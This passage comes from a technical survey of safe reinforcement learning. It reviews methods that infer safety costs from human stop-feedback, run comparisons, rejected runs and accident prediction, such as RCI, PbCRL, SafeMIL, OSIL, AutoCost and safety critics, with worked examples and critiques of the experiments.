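$$\text{time per label} \times \text{observations per catastrophe} \times \text{catastrophes needed}.$$

In Pong this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or about 4.4 hours. The untrained agent attempted catastrophes often, so few observations were needed to find each one. Labelled catastrophes take longer to collect from a safer agent. An agent that already avoided most catastrophes might attempt one in every 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would then take about 110 days.

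#### What the moment of a stop reveals

A person who stops a robot usually does so before the accident, and how long before depends on the person. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model the chance of a stop in state $s$ as

$$P(\text{stop} \mid s, \pi) = 1 - \exp\Big(-\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\, s_0 = s, \pi\Big]\Big).$$

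The expectation is the future cost that the supervisor foresees under the robot's policy $\pi$. Larger values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe a more cautious supervisor. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the robot will certainly enter a hazard in 20 steps, at a cost of 1. A supervisor with $\gamma = 0.8$ has about a 1% chance of stopping it now, while one with $\gamma = 0.98$ has a 49% chance. The hazard location inferred from a stop therefore depends on which supervisor stopped the robot.

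Poletti and colleagues used the model to infer the cost of five fixed hazards in Safety Gym. The resulting agent did better than agents trained without feedback, but the stops came from a program that followed the same model. Their survey was more informative. In it, 100 volunteers watched videos of a robot and said when, if ever, they would stop it. The paper compares the model's stopping times with the volunteers' for four episodes. In three of them, at least one setting of $\gamma$ gave a time close to the volunteers' median, but the model did not fit the fourth. The model seems a reasonable first description of when people stop a robot, but a learner would still have to find out how cautious its own supervisor is.

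Some methods interpret the stop in less detail. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that gives the agent a negative reward at the moment an intervention starts. The agent learns to avoid interventions, and the method doesn't need to assume that the person's correction was close to optimal. The reward still depends on how cautious the supervisor is, so an agent with a nervous supervisor will learn to keep further away from harmless things.

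### Spreading the cost of a stop over earlier steps

RLSF and TraCeS can collect new labels as the policy changes. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) consider a fixed collection of runs for which no new labels can be collected. An evaluator has stopped each unsafe run at its first unsafe step, which has a cost of 1, while every other step has a cost of 0.

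These labels are accurate but hard to learn from, because nearly all the costs are zero and the approach to an accident looks free. The method, Redistribution-based Cost Inference (RCI), moves some of the cost to earlier steps. A network reads each run from the beginning and predicts after every step whether the run will end in a violation. The inferred cost of a step is the change in that prediction:

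$$\tilde c_t = \hat C(\text{run up to } t) - \hat C(\text{run up to } t-1).$$

RCI adjusts the last step's cost so that the costs sum to the run's original label. Suppose a car's predictions over four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and the evaluator then stops it. The costs are 0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0.6, which sum to 1. If another car's predictions are 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and it finishes safely, its costs are 0.1, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.2, which sum to 0. The second car's cost is positive when it closes in on the vehicle ahead and negative when it drops back. In TraCeS, a step can never have a negative cost.

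Gelo and colleagues prove that redistribution doesn't change which policies meet the budget or which policy is best, because every run keeps its total cost. This holds however poor the predictions are. It would hold even if RCI put the whole cost on the first step of every unsafe run, so the theorem is little help in judging whether RCI assigns costs to the right steps. The proof also uses undiscounted sums. With discounting, moving a cost to an earlier step gives it more weight.

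The experiments are therefore the main evidence that the method assigns costs where they are useful. In one, a simulated car drove in highway traffic and was counted as unsafe if it came within 0.2 simulator units of another vehicle. In the other, a robot arm had to reach a target without entering a spherical hazard. For each experiment, Gelo and colleagues generated 5,000 runs with policies trained for reward alone and used a script to find the first unsafe step. They then trained policies with an algorithm that keeps them close to the recorded behaviour and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier.

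They report that RCI reduced violations roughly fivefold across the two environments with no statistically significant loss of reward, though a real loss could easily go undetected with only a few training runs. RCI also had fewer violations than the same algorithm with the original stop labels or with a classifier trained to recognise unsafe runs and their stopping points. On the highway, the estimated future cost under the original labels was close to zero even when the car was dangerously near another. With RCI, the estimate rose gradually as the car approached.

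Gelo and colleagues also simulated unreliable supervisors. They shifted the stopping points by up to 15 steps in either direction, and separately reversed the labels of 20% of the runs. Violations rose less with RCI than with the other two ways of using the labels, probably because spreading the cost over many steps makes the exact stopping point less important. The test is sensible, but it doesn't cover a cautious supervisor who consistently stops runs early, because the shifts were early and late equally often.

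The gradual rise in cost may make RCI's costs hard to reuse, because they depend on what usually happened next in the recorded runs. If reckless drivers in those runs often had a near miss after being 30 metres behind a truck, RCI will assign a cost to that position, even for a careful driver who is in no danger there. The same problem would arise for a robot with better brakes, because the recorded approach would no longer predict an accident. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that RCI finds statistical associations and cannot identify which actions caused the violation. They tested it only in the environments that supplied the data.

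*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, comparisons between different runs narrow down the possible rewards strictly more than emergency stops do. A stop shows only that the supervisor preferred ending a run to letting it continue, so it compares the run with its own beginning, not with other runs.

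## Learning costs from comparisons and from rejected runs

An evaluator can also compare two runs and say which was safer. A passenger, for example, may be sure that a drive was safer than the previous one without knowing whether it was safe enough. But a ranking from safest to least safe does not show which runs are safe enough.

### From a ranking to a cost

The usual way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assigns a number to each run, here the total inferred cost $\hat C(\tau)$. The probability that the evaluator judges run 1 safer than run 2 depends only on the difference:

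$$P(\tau_1 \text{ is safer than } \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_2) - \hat C(\tau_1)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A neural network supplies a cost for each step, and $\hat C$ is their sum, so comparing whole runs also trains the costs of individual steps.

Suppose runs A, B and C have inferred costs of 1, 2 and 4. The model gives a 73% chance that the evaluator prefers A to B, 88% for B over C, and 95% for A over C. If we add 10 to every cost, they become 11, 12 and 14, but the three probabilities stay the same because the differences do. With a budget of 5, all three runs are safe under the first set of costs and none is under the second, but comparisons can't show which set is right, however many we collect.

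Comparisons can also be poor evidence of how far apart two runs are. If evaluators sometimes make mistakes, the learner can estimate the gap from how often they disagree. But an evaluator who never makes mistakes will always prefer a run with a cost of 20, whether the other run's cost is 21 or 200. The data then contain only the order of the runs, which isn't enough to check a budget on their average cost.

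### Adding a threshold

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, fix the missing threshold by asking for more feedback. In their method, PbCRL, the evaluator compares two runs and also labels each as safe or unsafe, depending on whether its total true cost is within a hidden budget. The method treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary run that uses up the budget exactly. It sets that run's inferred cost to 0, which gives

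$$P(\tau \text{ is safe}) = \sigma\big(-\hat C(\tau)\big).$$

A negative total now means a run is safe, and the policy must keep its expected inferred cost at or below 0. If the evaluator labels B safe and C unsafe, the learner can subtract 3 from each original cost to get −2, −1 and 1.

The step costs have to account for the budget. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps and may include 20 violations. If each violation costs 0.98 and every other step costs −0.02, a run with exactly 20 violations has a total cost of 0, ignoring discounting. These are the true costs, 1 for a violation and 0 for any other step, with 0.02 subtracted from each.

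The threshold therefore comes entirely from the safety labels, the same kind that TraCeS uses, so the evaluator still has to make the absolute judgement that comparisons were supposed to avoid.

### Making unsafe runs cost more

A cost function can rank every run correctly and put the threshold in the right place but still get the average cost wrong. Li and colleagues argue that true costs usually have a heavy tail, meaning that a few runs are far worse than the rest, because one collision often leads to others. They found that the plain Bradley–Terry method produced a more symmetric distribution and underestimated the average.

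For example, suppose four runs have a true cost of 10 and a fifth has a cost of 80. The average is 24, which exceeds a budget of 20. A learner might assign −1 to each of the four safe runs and 3.5 to the unsafe one. These values classify every run correctly, but their average is −0.1, so the policy appears to meet the constraint.

PbCRL corrects for this with what Li and colleagues call a dead zone, a margin $\delta$ that unsafe runs must clear. The loss for the safety labels is

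$$L = -\sum_{\text{safe runs}} \log \sigma\big(-\hat C(\tau)\big)\; - \sum_{\text{unsafe runs}} \log \sigma\big(\hat C(\tau) - \delta\big).$$

If an unsafe run has an inferred cost of 1, the loss pushes that cost up with a strength of 0.27 without a margin and 0.5 with a margin of 1. In the five-run example, raising the unsafe run's cost from 3.5 to 4.5 raises the average to 0.1, and the learner detects the violation.

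Li and colleagues prove that training with the margin gives every unsafe run a higher cost than training without it, and conclude that the learned distribution has a heavier tail. The proof treats each run's cost separately and includes only the safety loss, whereas a real network shares its parameters between runs and is also trained on comparisons. The result also doesn't show that the tail has the right shape. The theorem would hold if the margin raised the cost of every unsafe run by the same amount, even if one run had 21 violations and another had 200.

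A third term in the loss rewards the network for giving different runs different costs, because a policy learns little from costs that are all nearly equal. On the Goal task, removing this term barely changed the final cost but reduced the return from 23.4 to 20.7. Multiplying its weight by ten reduced the return to 6.5, so the weight needs careful tuning.

Training has two stages. The network first learns from 18,000 queries about recorded runs. PPO-Lagrangian then trains the policy with the inferred cost, while another 2,000 queries about the new policy's runs correct the network. The second stage also adjusts the margin to try to match the predicted share of unsafe runs to the labelled share. On Goal, the average cost was 18.5 with the extra queries and 22.7 without them, against a budget of 20.

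In the robot and driving experiments, a script answered all the queries using the true cost. The recorded runs used in the first stage came from a PPO-Lagrangian agent, which in this paper means an agent trained with the true cost. A designer with a new safety problem would not have such an agent.

### Results on Goal, Push and Button

Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with the plain Bradley–Terry method, adapted from work on language models, and with the label-based RLSF. Each method had 20,000 queries. The table shows the Point robot's return followed by its true cost, both averaged over five training runs.

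| Task (budget) | PPO-Lagrangian with true cost | PbCRL | Plain Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| Push (35) | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 |
| Button (40) | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 |

PbCRL stayed within the budget on all three tasks. Its return was almost the same as when training with the true cost on Goal and Button, and a third lower on Push. The plain method exceeded the budget by 20% to 35%. The plain method also used the safety labels, so a missing threshold did not cause its failure.

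Nearly all of the difference in safety seems to come from the margin. When Li and colleagues set it to zero and kept the rest of PbCRL, the average cost rose to 28.1 on Goal and 42.5 on Push, slightly higher than with the plain method. Raising the margin from 1 to 2 reduced the costs to 16.5 and 30.9 and also lowered the returns a little. The margin in effect adjusts how cautious the agent is, and someone has to choose its starting value.

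The evidence for the heavy-tail explanation is mixed. On the three navigation tasks, the distribution of PbCRL's inferred costs was much closer to the true one than the plain method's, as measured by the Wasserstein distance (how far one distribution must move to match another). In a driving test with a blocked road, however, the distances were almost identical, at 5.9 for PbCRL and 6.0 for the plain method, yet only the plain method exceeded the cost limit. A better match to the true distribution therefore can't be the whole reason PbCRL's policies were safer.

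The Button results also show that a cost network's accuracy is a poor guide to the policy's safety. The plain method's network was slightly more accurate than PbCRL's, at 82% against 80%, but its policy had a much higher cost.

Li and colleagues also reversed some of the comparison labels to imitate mistakes. On Goal, PbCRL's distance from the true distribution rose from 16.8 to 36.8 with 10% noise, and at 30% it was slightly larger than the plain method's. They measured only the costs in this test, so the effect on policies is unknown.

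### Was the label-based method tested fairly?

RLSF's policies were safe but nearly useless in this comparison. Its inferred cost averaged 89.5 on Goal, where the true cost was 8.2, and 78.0 on Button, where the true cost was 4.3. Because the inferred cost was far above the budget, the Lagrange multiplier would have kept rising and suppressed the reward. Li and colleagues attribute the overestimates to feedback about long segments or whole runs, which makes RLSF treat many safe steps as unsafe.

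This is a weakness, but Chirra and colleagues had already found that whole-run labels fail on Goal and Push, and used step labels there instead. With step labels, the inferred cost on Goal closely followed the true cost. On Push, where both papers used a budget of 35, RLSF had a return of 2.7 at a cost of 30.5, not far from PbCRL's return of 3.2 at a cost of 34.9. Chirra and colleagues did not test Button.

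Li and colleagues don't state the segment length they used for RLSF. If each segment was a whole run, as their explanation suggests, they tested the method with feedback that its developers had found unsuitable for these tasks. In that case, the results aren't evidence that labels are generally worse than comparisons.

However, the comparison does show that PbCRL can learn from less feedback than RLSF. With a budget of 20,000 queries, PbCRL learned a useful cost and RLSF did not. RLSF needed far more step labels than that on Goal in its own experiments, and 20,000 would cover only 20 runs.

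### Learning from a pile of rejected runs

Companies may already have records of behaviour they want to avoid, such as vehicle accidents, and a much larger collection of unlabelled ordinary runs. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) learns from these two collections alone, without step-level costs or rewards and without interacting with the environment.

In their terminology, a non-preferred run performs the task well but breaks the safety rule. The unlabelled collection mixes such runs with safe ones. If the algorithm compared a rejected run with one unlabelled run, it might by chance pick two that were equally unsafe. SafeMIL therefore compares groups of $K$ runs and uses the Bradley–Terry model to give the rejected group the higher average cost. If a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled runs is safe, the chance that a group of $K$ contains at least one safe run is

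$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^K .$$

If 10% of runs are safe, the chance of getting at least one safe run is 10% with a single run, 57% with a group of 8 and almost 100% with a group of 128, the size used in the main experiments.

The theory assumes that all rejected runs have similar costs. If they each cost 50, an unlabelled group with one safe run and one run that costs 200 has a higher average cost than the rejected group, so the comparison would rank the two groups in the wrong order. Larger groups should make this error rarer if the rejected runs are worse on average. In practice, groups of 64 or 128 worked better than single runs on a swimming task, but groups of 1 and 8 did slightly better on Goal.

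To save computation, the algorithm compares segments of 5 or 10 steps instead of full runs. Some segments of a rejected run are safe, and the method relies on the group average to outweigh them.

SafeMIL then trains a policy by behaviour cloning, which copies recorded actions. It copies all the unlabelled runs but gives each one a weight:

$$w(\tau) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat c(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

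The experiments set $\beta$ to 0.5, which gives a run with a total inferred cost of 0.5 a weight of 0.37 and a run with a cost of 2 a weight of 0.02. The policy therefore learns mostly from the runs that least resemble the rejected ones.

This weighting works without the missing threshold, because adding the same constant to every run's cost multiplies all the weights by the same factor, and the policy still copies the runs in the same proportions. But the method can find the safest recorded runs without establishing that any of them is safe enough.

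Burnwal and colleagues used 50 rejected and 200 unlabelled runs for each of six tasks. In the table, excess cost is the policy's average cost minus that of a reference agent trained on the same data with the true rewards and costs. The last two columns show the average returns of the safe runs and of the rejected runs.

| Task | Excess cost, SafeMIL | Excess cost, best alternative | Return, safe runs | Return, rejected runs |
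|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker speed limit | 1.2 | 6.9 | 2,502 | 2,941 |
| Swimmer speed limit | 10.2 | 60.4 | 129 | 210 |
| Ant speed limit | 0.9 | 25.7 | 1,865 | 2,865 |
| Point Circle | 39.2 | 4.8 | 39.2 | 50.2 |
| Point Goal | 5.6 | 10.3 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
| Point Button | −10.3 | −15.4 | 27.7 | 30.1 |

SafeMIL was clearly safer on the three speed tasks, and its return there was 87% to 99% of the reference agent's. Burnwal and colleagues report a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best alternative, but the median doesn't reflect a large failure on Circle, where SafeMIL's excess cost was eight times that of the best alternative. The best alternative on Circle learned from ordinary Bradley–Terry comparisons between rejected and unlabelled runs, without SafeMIL's large groups.

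### Staying close to the recordings

A few months later, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) proposed a second method in *OSIL*. Unlike their first, it does not assume that each unlabelled run is either safe or clearly unsafe. The runs may have any level of cost, as long as they perform the task well.

OSIL's cost network also uses the Bradley–Terry model, but compares one short rejected segment with one short unlabelled segment at a time. Many of these comparisons will be wrong, because some unlabelled runs are just as dangerous as the rejected ones. The researchers expect rejected runs to cost more on average, which is enough for the network to learn from. A second loss encourages the network to represent steps from the same segment in similar ways. Removing this loss made the learned policies less safe.

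The algorithm then trains a safety critic, $Q$, to predict future inferred cost. The policy minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[Q(s_0, \pi(s_0))\big],$$

where $s_0$ is a starting state. The first term makes the policy copy the recorded actions, and the second steers it away from predicted danger. SafeMIL can only choose which recordings to copy, whereas this objective lets the policy take a safer action than the recorded one.

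The algorithm has no reward to learn from, so it copies recorded runs instead. Burnwal and colleagues prove a bound on how far a policy's return can fall below that of the policy that produced the recordings, provided the two choose similar actions in every state. The bound is loose because it includes a factor of $2/(1-\gamma)$, which is 200 for a discount factor of 0.99. The algorithm also enforces similarity only on average over the recorded states. The bound therefore gives a reason to copy high-return runs but little assurance about the final return.

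This objective has no safety budget either. OSIL compares the policy's predicted cost with that of the recorded actions, whereas a Lagrange multiplier would compare it with a budget. The weight $\alpha$ rises when the policy's predicted cost is higher than that of the recorded actions and falls when it is lower. If the policy's predicted cost is 1 higher in every starting state, $\alpha$ is 2.7 times its base value. If all the recordings are dangerous, a policy only slightly safer than they are will already face a lower penalty.

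On the same six types of task, OSIL's policies were about as safe as those of a reference agent trained with the true rewards and costs. Averaged over all tasks, OSIL was nearly 2.8 times safer than the best alternative. It also did better than the alternatives on Circle, even when the researchers reduced the number of rejected runs from 50 to 5, although it performed worse with fewer runs. They did not compare OSIL with SafeMIL, and the two papers measured cost relative to different reference agents, so it is unclear how much OSIL improves on SafeMIL, if at all.

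### Why was the run rejected?

Both methods assume that evaluators reject a run because it is unsafe, but real evaluators might reject one because it was slow, uncomfortable or unsuccessful. The experiments barely test this assumption. In SafeMIL's data, the researchers chose rejected runs from the quarter of runs with the highest true cost and safe runs from the quarter with the lowest.

Suppose passengers reject 50 taxi rides, 30 because the car followed too closely and 20 because it drove too slowly. If slow driving appears in 40% of the rejected rides but only 5% of the unlabelled ones, the network will give slow driving a cost, because it helps to distinguish the two collections. The policy will then copy fewer slow rides, even though they may be the safest.

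Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL is robust when some of the rejected runs do not have a high cost. This is encouraging if evaluators occasionally reject a run by mistake, since such errors mostly weaken the evidence. It is a bigger problem if evaluators consistently reject runs for a second reason besides high cost, because the network will learn that reason as part of the cost, and more data from the same evaluators won't remove it.

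On all six tasks in SafeMIL's data, the rejected runs earned more reward on average than the safe ones, by as much as 63% for Swimmer. A network could therefore separate the two groups partly by recognising behaviour that earns reward. This does little harm in the speed tasks, because running faster both earns the reward and breaks the rule.

The Goal task is a cleaner test, since the rejected and safe runs had almost the same return and differed mainly in their collisions. SafeMIL's excess cost was about half that of the best alternative. This supports the claim that the method can detect danger itself, but the improvement is much smaller than on the speed tasks. In the worst fifth of its runs, the excess cost was still 40.7, compared with 49.0 for the best alternative.

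A designer can avoid much of this ambiguity by using records with a known reason for rejection. Accident reports and red-light offences, which Burnwal and colleagues suggest as sources, are less ambiguous than general complaints.

### No tests on a new robot or task

None of the three papers reuses an inferred cost after changing the robot, dynamics or task. Li and colleagues also applied PbCRL to driving and to a language model, but these were separate problems with their own training data. They also tried a uniform budget of 20 on all the robot tasks, but this doesn't test reuse either, because the safety labels depend on the budget. On Button, the return fell from 8.7 to 1.8 under this tighter budget, and an agent with the true cost did only slightly better.

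PbCRL's cost could allow too many violations in a longer task, even if the robot and its surroundings stayed the same. In the earlier example, a cost of 0.98 for a violation and −0.02 for any other step allows 20 violations in 1,000 steps. Over 2,000 steps, it allows 40, because every safe step subtracts 0.02 from the total and so offsets part of a later violation. A designer who wanted to keep the limit at 20 would need to know how much of each step's cost came from the budget, but the network outputs only the combined cost.

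The costs in SafeMIL and OSIL have no built-in budget, so a designer could set a new one. But the scale of these costs comes from comparisons between two particular collections of runs, and the designer would need new safety labels to decide what total cost is acceptable. The speed tasks would be a demanding test of this approach on a new robot, because the network may have learned to recognise speed from one robot's joint movements.

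## Predicting danger from the agent's own accidents

When a robot falls over or drops what it is holding, a program can usually detect the accident without an evaluator. But a penalty applied only when the robot falls comes too late to discourage the stumble that led to it. An agent can get an earlier warning if it learns which states and actions tend to come before its accidents and is penalised for those too.

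### Comparing accident runs with all runs

Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, train a classifier to estimate the probability that an action in a given state leads to an accident. The obvious design would compare state-action pairs from accident runs with pairs known to be safe. Zhang and Guo avoid this because it is hard to establish that a pair never leads to an accident. Their classifier compares pairs from accident runs with pairs from all runs, including the accident runs. Its ideal output is

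$$F(s,a) = \frac{p(s,a \mid \text{accident})\; p(\text{accident})}{p(s,a \mid \text{accident})\; p(\text{accident}) + p(s,a)},$$

where $p(\text{accident})$ is the share of runs that end in an accident. Bayes' theorem then gives the risk:

$$p(\text{accident} \mid s,a) = \frac{F(s,a)}{1 - F(s,a)} .$$

Suppose a pair appears once in each of 40 runs, and 10 of those runs end in an accident. Then $F = 10/(10+40) = 0.2$, and the risk is $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, which is the share of the 40 runs that ended in an accident. Zhang and Guo cap $F$ at 0.5 so that the risk can't exceed 1.

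For whole runs, this risk is 1 minus the ideal score in RLSF, so a harmless doorway that the agent passes through before many accidents would look risky here too. The derivation refers to pairs from the whole accident run, but the algorithm's pseudocode stores only the last pair before each accident as a dangerous example. This would mostly keep the doorway from looking risky, but the network could then predict danger earlier only if it treated earlier states as similar to the final one.

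The algorithm ends a training run early if the risk exceeds a threshold $\eta$, which was 0.9 in the experiments. It also replaces the reward $r$ with $r - \lambda\, p(\text{accident} \mid s,a)$, so the risk serves as the inferred cost.

### How large the penalty has to be

Zhang and Guo derive a lower bound on $\lambda$ from a worst case. An accident run of $H$ steps earns the highest possible reward, $r_{\max}$, at every step, while a safe run of the same length earns only the lowest, $r_{\min}$. The penalty has to make the accident run worth less. If the risk passes $\eta$ after $T$ steps, the accident run pays at least $\lambda\eta$ at each remaining step, so it is enough that

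$$\lambda > \frac{(1-\gamma^H)(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{\eta\,\gamma^{T}\,(1-\gamma^{H-T})}, \qquad T = \left\lfloor \frac{\eta - p_0}{1 - p_0}\, H \right\rfloor .$$

The formula for $T$ assumes that the risk rises in a straight line from $p_0$ at the first step to 1 at the accident.

With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99, $\eta = 0.9$ and $p_0 = 0$, an accident after 100 steps requires a multiplier $\lambda$ above about 18. Lowering $\eta$ to 0.5 reduces this to about 5. With $\eta = 0.9$, an accident after 1,000 steps requires a multiplier above about 15,000, because discounting makes penalties that start at step 900 almost negligible. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when a new accident raises the bound, but never lowers it, so one late accident could leave the agent with a penalty that far outweighs the reward.

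The straight-line assumption is also doubtful for a walking robot, which may be stable for a long time and then trip. If the risk in the 100-step run passes 0.9 only five steps before the fall, the multiplier has to exceed 37 instead of 18. The derivation also assumes that a safe run receives no penalty, but the classifier will assign some risk to safe steps that resemble steps from accident runs.

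Zhang and Guo tested the method on four simulated robots: Ant, Cheetah, Hopper and Humanoid. Each robot trained in three runs of a million steps, and falls counted as accidents. They compared the method with two others based on Lagrange multipliers and with SMBPO, which predicts accidents using a learned model of the dynamics. The new method and SMBPO achieved high returns with few falls, while the two Lagrangian methods had much lower returns and more falls. SMBPO was slightly better on Ant and Cheetah, where the new method's classifier needed more accidents before it became useful, and worse on Hopper and Humanoid.

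These results are encouraging for a method that doesn't model the dynamics, but the tasks gave even an agent with no safety term a reason to stay upright, because a fall ended the run and any further reward. The tests give little indication of what would happen where dangerous actions earn more reward than safe ones. Zhang and Guo also did not reuse the classifier on another task.

### How an accident's cost spreads back to earlier actions

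A safety critic also estimates the chance of a future accident, but it learns from single steps instead of whole runs. It uses dynamic programming, which calculates the long-term value of an action from the value of the next one. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train their critic to satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1 - I(s)\big)\,\gamma\; \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

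where $I(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is an accident and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next state, and $a'$ is the action that the policy takes there. An accident has a value of 1. Any other step has $\gamma$ times the expected value of the step after it.

Suppose a robot always drives forward towards a staircase. It passes through positions A, B and C, and the next step takes it over the edge. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and suppose each training pass updates every step once, using the values from the previous pass.

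| Training pass | Forward at A | Forward at B | Forward at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

After the first pass, the only warning is at C, where the robot is about to fall. Two passes later, the warning has reached A. The discount factor determines how quickly the warning fades with distance from the fall. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the final values at A, B and C would be 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5.

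The critic can also combine evidence from separate runs. Suppose one run goes from A to B and stops there safely, while another starts at B and ends in a fall. No accident run contains A, so the classifier has no direct evidence that A is dangerous. The critic still assigns a positive value to driving forward from A, because that leads to B, where the policy sometimes drives on and falls. But mistakes spread in the same way, so if the critic wrongly gives a safe action at C a high value, A and B will look dangerous too.

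The designer can subtract the estimate from the reward, as Zhang and Guo do with their classifier's output, or block any action whose estimate is too high. Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, multiply the reward by the probability that the run stays safe. In the earlier choice between a safe action worth 7 and a risky one worth 10 with a 30% chance of a collision, the risky action would be worth $10 \times 0.7 = 7$, the same as the safe one. If its reward were 16, it would be worth 11.2, more than the safe action despite the penalty. Mhamed and Gu therefore also consider raising the probability to a higher power. With a power of 3, the risky action would be worth only $16 \times 0.7^3 \approx 5.5$.

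A critic that underestimates danger can let the agent take actions that cause accidents, so *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* deliberately trains its critic to overestimate the probability of failure. The method needs only a signal for catastrophic failure and provides bounds on the probability of failure during training. Later tests of safety representations show a drawback of this caution.

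### Searching for a denser cost

In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) search by trial and error for an early warning of danger. They found that agents trained with two standard algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), still entered hazards in Safety Gym with a cost limit of zero. Lowering the limit to $-1$ eliminated violations for CPO but greatly reduced its reward, and made little difference to PPO-Lagrangian. A handwritten cost for every step that brought the robot closer to a hazard helped PPO-Lagrangian but made CPO perform worse.

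He and colleagues therefore search for an additional cost that works with both algorithms. Each candidate is a tiny neural network with 41 parameters that takes only hazard-sensor readings as input. The search starts with 50 random candidates. For each candidate, it trains an agent with each algorithm on the sum of the candidate cost and the true cost. It keeps the 10% of candidates whose agents had the fewest violations, changes their parameters at random to produce the next generation, and repeats. If more than 10% of the candidates produce agents with no violations, it keeps those whose agents earned the highest reward.

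After seven generations, the best candidate added a margin of cost around each hazard. With this cost, both algorithms converged to zero violations on the original task, Point Goal. Manually tripling the size of the hazards also achieved zero violations, but with much less reward. Without a new search, the same cost also produced zero violations when pillars replaced the hazards, when Point had to push a box, and when Car replaced Point. With Doggo, it worked only for PPO-Lagrangian, because CPO did not learn the task.

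This is one of the broader transfer results for a learned cost, covering changes of task, obstacle and body. The choice of inputs helps explain the transfer, as it did when Chirra and colleagues moved a cost from Point to Doggo. But the agents also received the true cost in every new environment. When He and colleagues removed the true cost on the original task, neither algorithm reached zero violations, so the learned cost can supplement a known safety rule but can't replace one.

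"Zero violations" also describes only the trained policies, averaged over five training runs, not the training itself. The first generation alone required 100 training runs, all in simulation and many with frequent collisions. The sum of the two costs never fell to zero, even when the true cost did. With a limit of zero, this makes PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier keep rising, which may explain some of the agents' lost reward.

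### Taking a safety critic to a new task

Srinivasan and colleagues designed their critic for reuse. The agent first learns an easier task in a setting where accidents are acceptable, then starts a harder task with the pretrained policy and critic. In each state, the algorithm samples several actions, removes those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, and chooses among the rest. If none is safe enough, it takes the least risky one. A Lagrange multiplier also penalises the policy for proposing risky actions. The published algorithm does not update the critic during the second task, so the second task directly tests how well the critic transfers.

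They tried it on three simulated problems:

- A point moves towards a goal with random disturbances. It can take a narrow bridge between two lava pits or a longer, safer route. With the pretrained critic, it fell in only about 1% of the time while learning.
- Minitaur, a four-legged robot, learns to run at 0.4 metres per second after practising at 0.3. It fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as an agent with the same pretraining but no critic.
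- A robot hand with 24 joints turns a cube further than it did in practice. It dropped the cube less often than with any other method, although the agent without a critic became better at the task.

The comparison agent also started from a policy trained on the easier task, so the difference in accidents is good evidence that the critic itself helped. But the changes between tasks were modest. Minitaur kept the same body and ran a third faster, and the cube task was a harder version of the same movement. Srinivasan and colleagues also increased the friction of Minitaur's feet in one variant and report that the method still worked, but they did not test a more slippery floor.

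They prove that every policy during the second task stays within the risk threshold, under four assumptions. The critic must be exact, every action that can cause an accident must do so with more than a minimum probability, every safe state must offer a safe action, and the pretraining data must cover all the states and actions that the agent will encounter. The last assumption is the hardest to meet in a new task. For example, a robot that runs faster than it has ever run is likely to reach states that the data doesn't cover. The exact critic is also defined for the old dynamics, so the theorem no longer applies if the friction changes.

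### Why the estimate depends on the old policy

The values in the staircase table are correct only for a robot that always drives forward, because the danger of approaching the staircase depends on what the robot does next. If the robot instead turns away at C half the time, and is safe when it does, the value of driving forward at B falls from 0.81 to $0.9 \times (0.5 \times 0.9) = 0.405$. If it always turns away at C, the value falls to zero.

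During pretraining, the agent has to try dangerous actions to learn about accidents. But if the critic learns from all of that experience, it may rate a sensible action as risky because a reckless policy followed it with a dangerous one. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on a policy that the critic itself restricts. This gives a more useful estimate of how dangerous an action is if the agent behaves carefully afterwards.

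A critic's values also depend on the dynamics. Suppose the robot always turns away at C, but on a wet floor it slides over the edge half the time. Turning at C now has a value of 0.45, and driving forward at B has a value of 0.405. A critic trained on the dry floor still gives both actions a value of zero and would allow them. Like a backward reachable tube, a critic combines where the accident happens with how well the robot can avoid it. Its values also reflect the behaviour of the policy that supplied the data.

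### Giving the agent the warning as information

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, add a prediction of danger to the agent's observations. Their network takes the current state and outputs a probability for each range of steps until the next unsafe state, up to a fixed horizon. After each run, the algorithm labels every state with the number of steps left before an accident, or with the horizon if there was none. The policy receives this prediction along with its usual sensor readings and learns how to use it.

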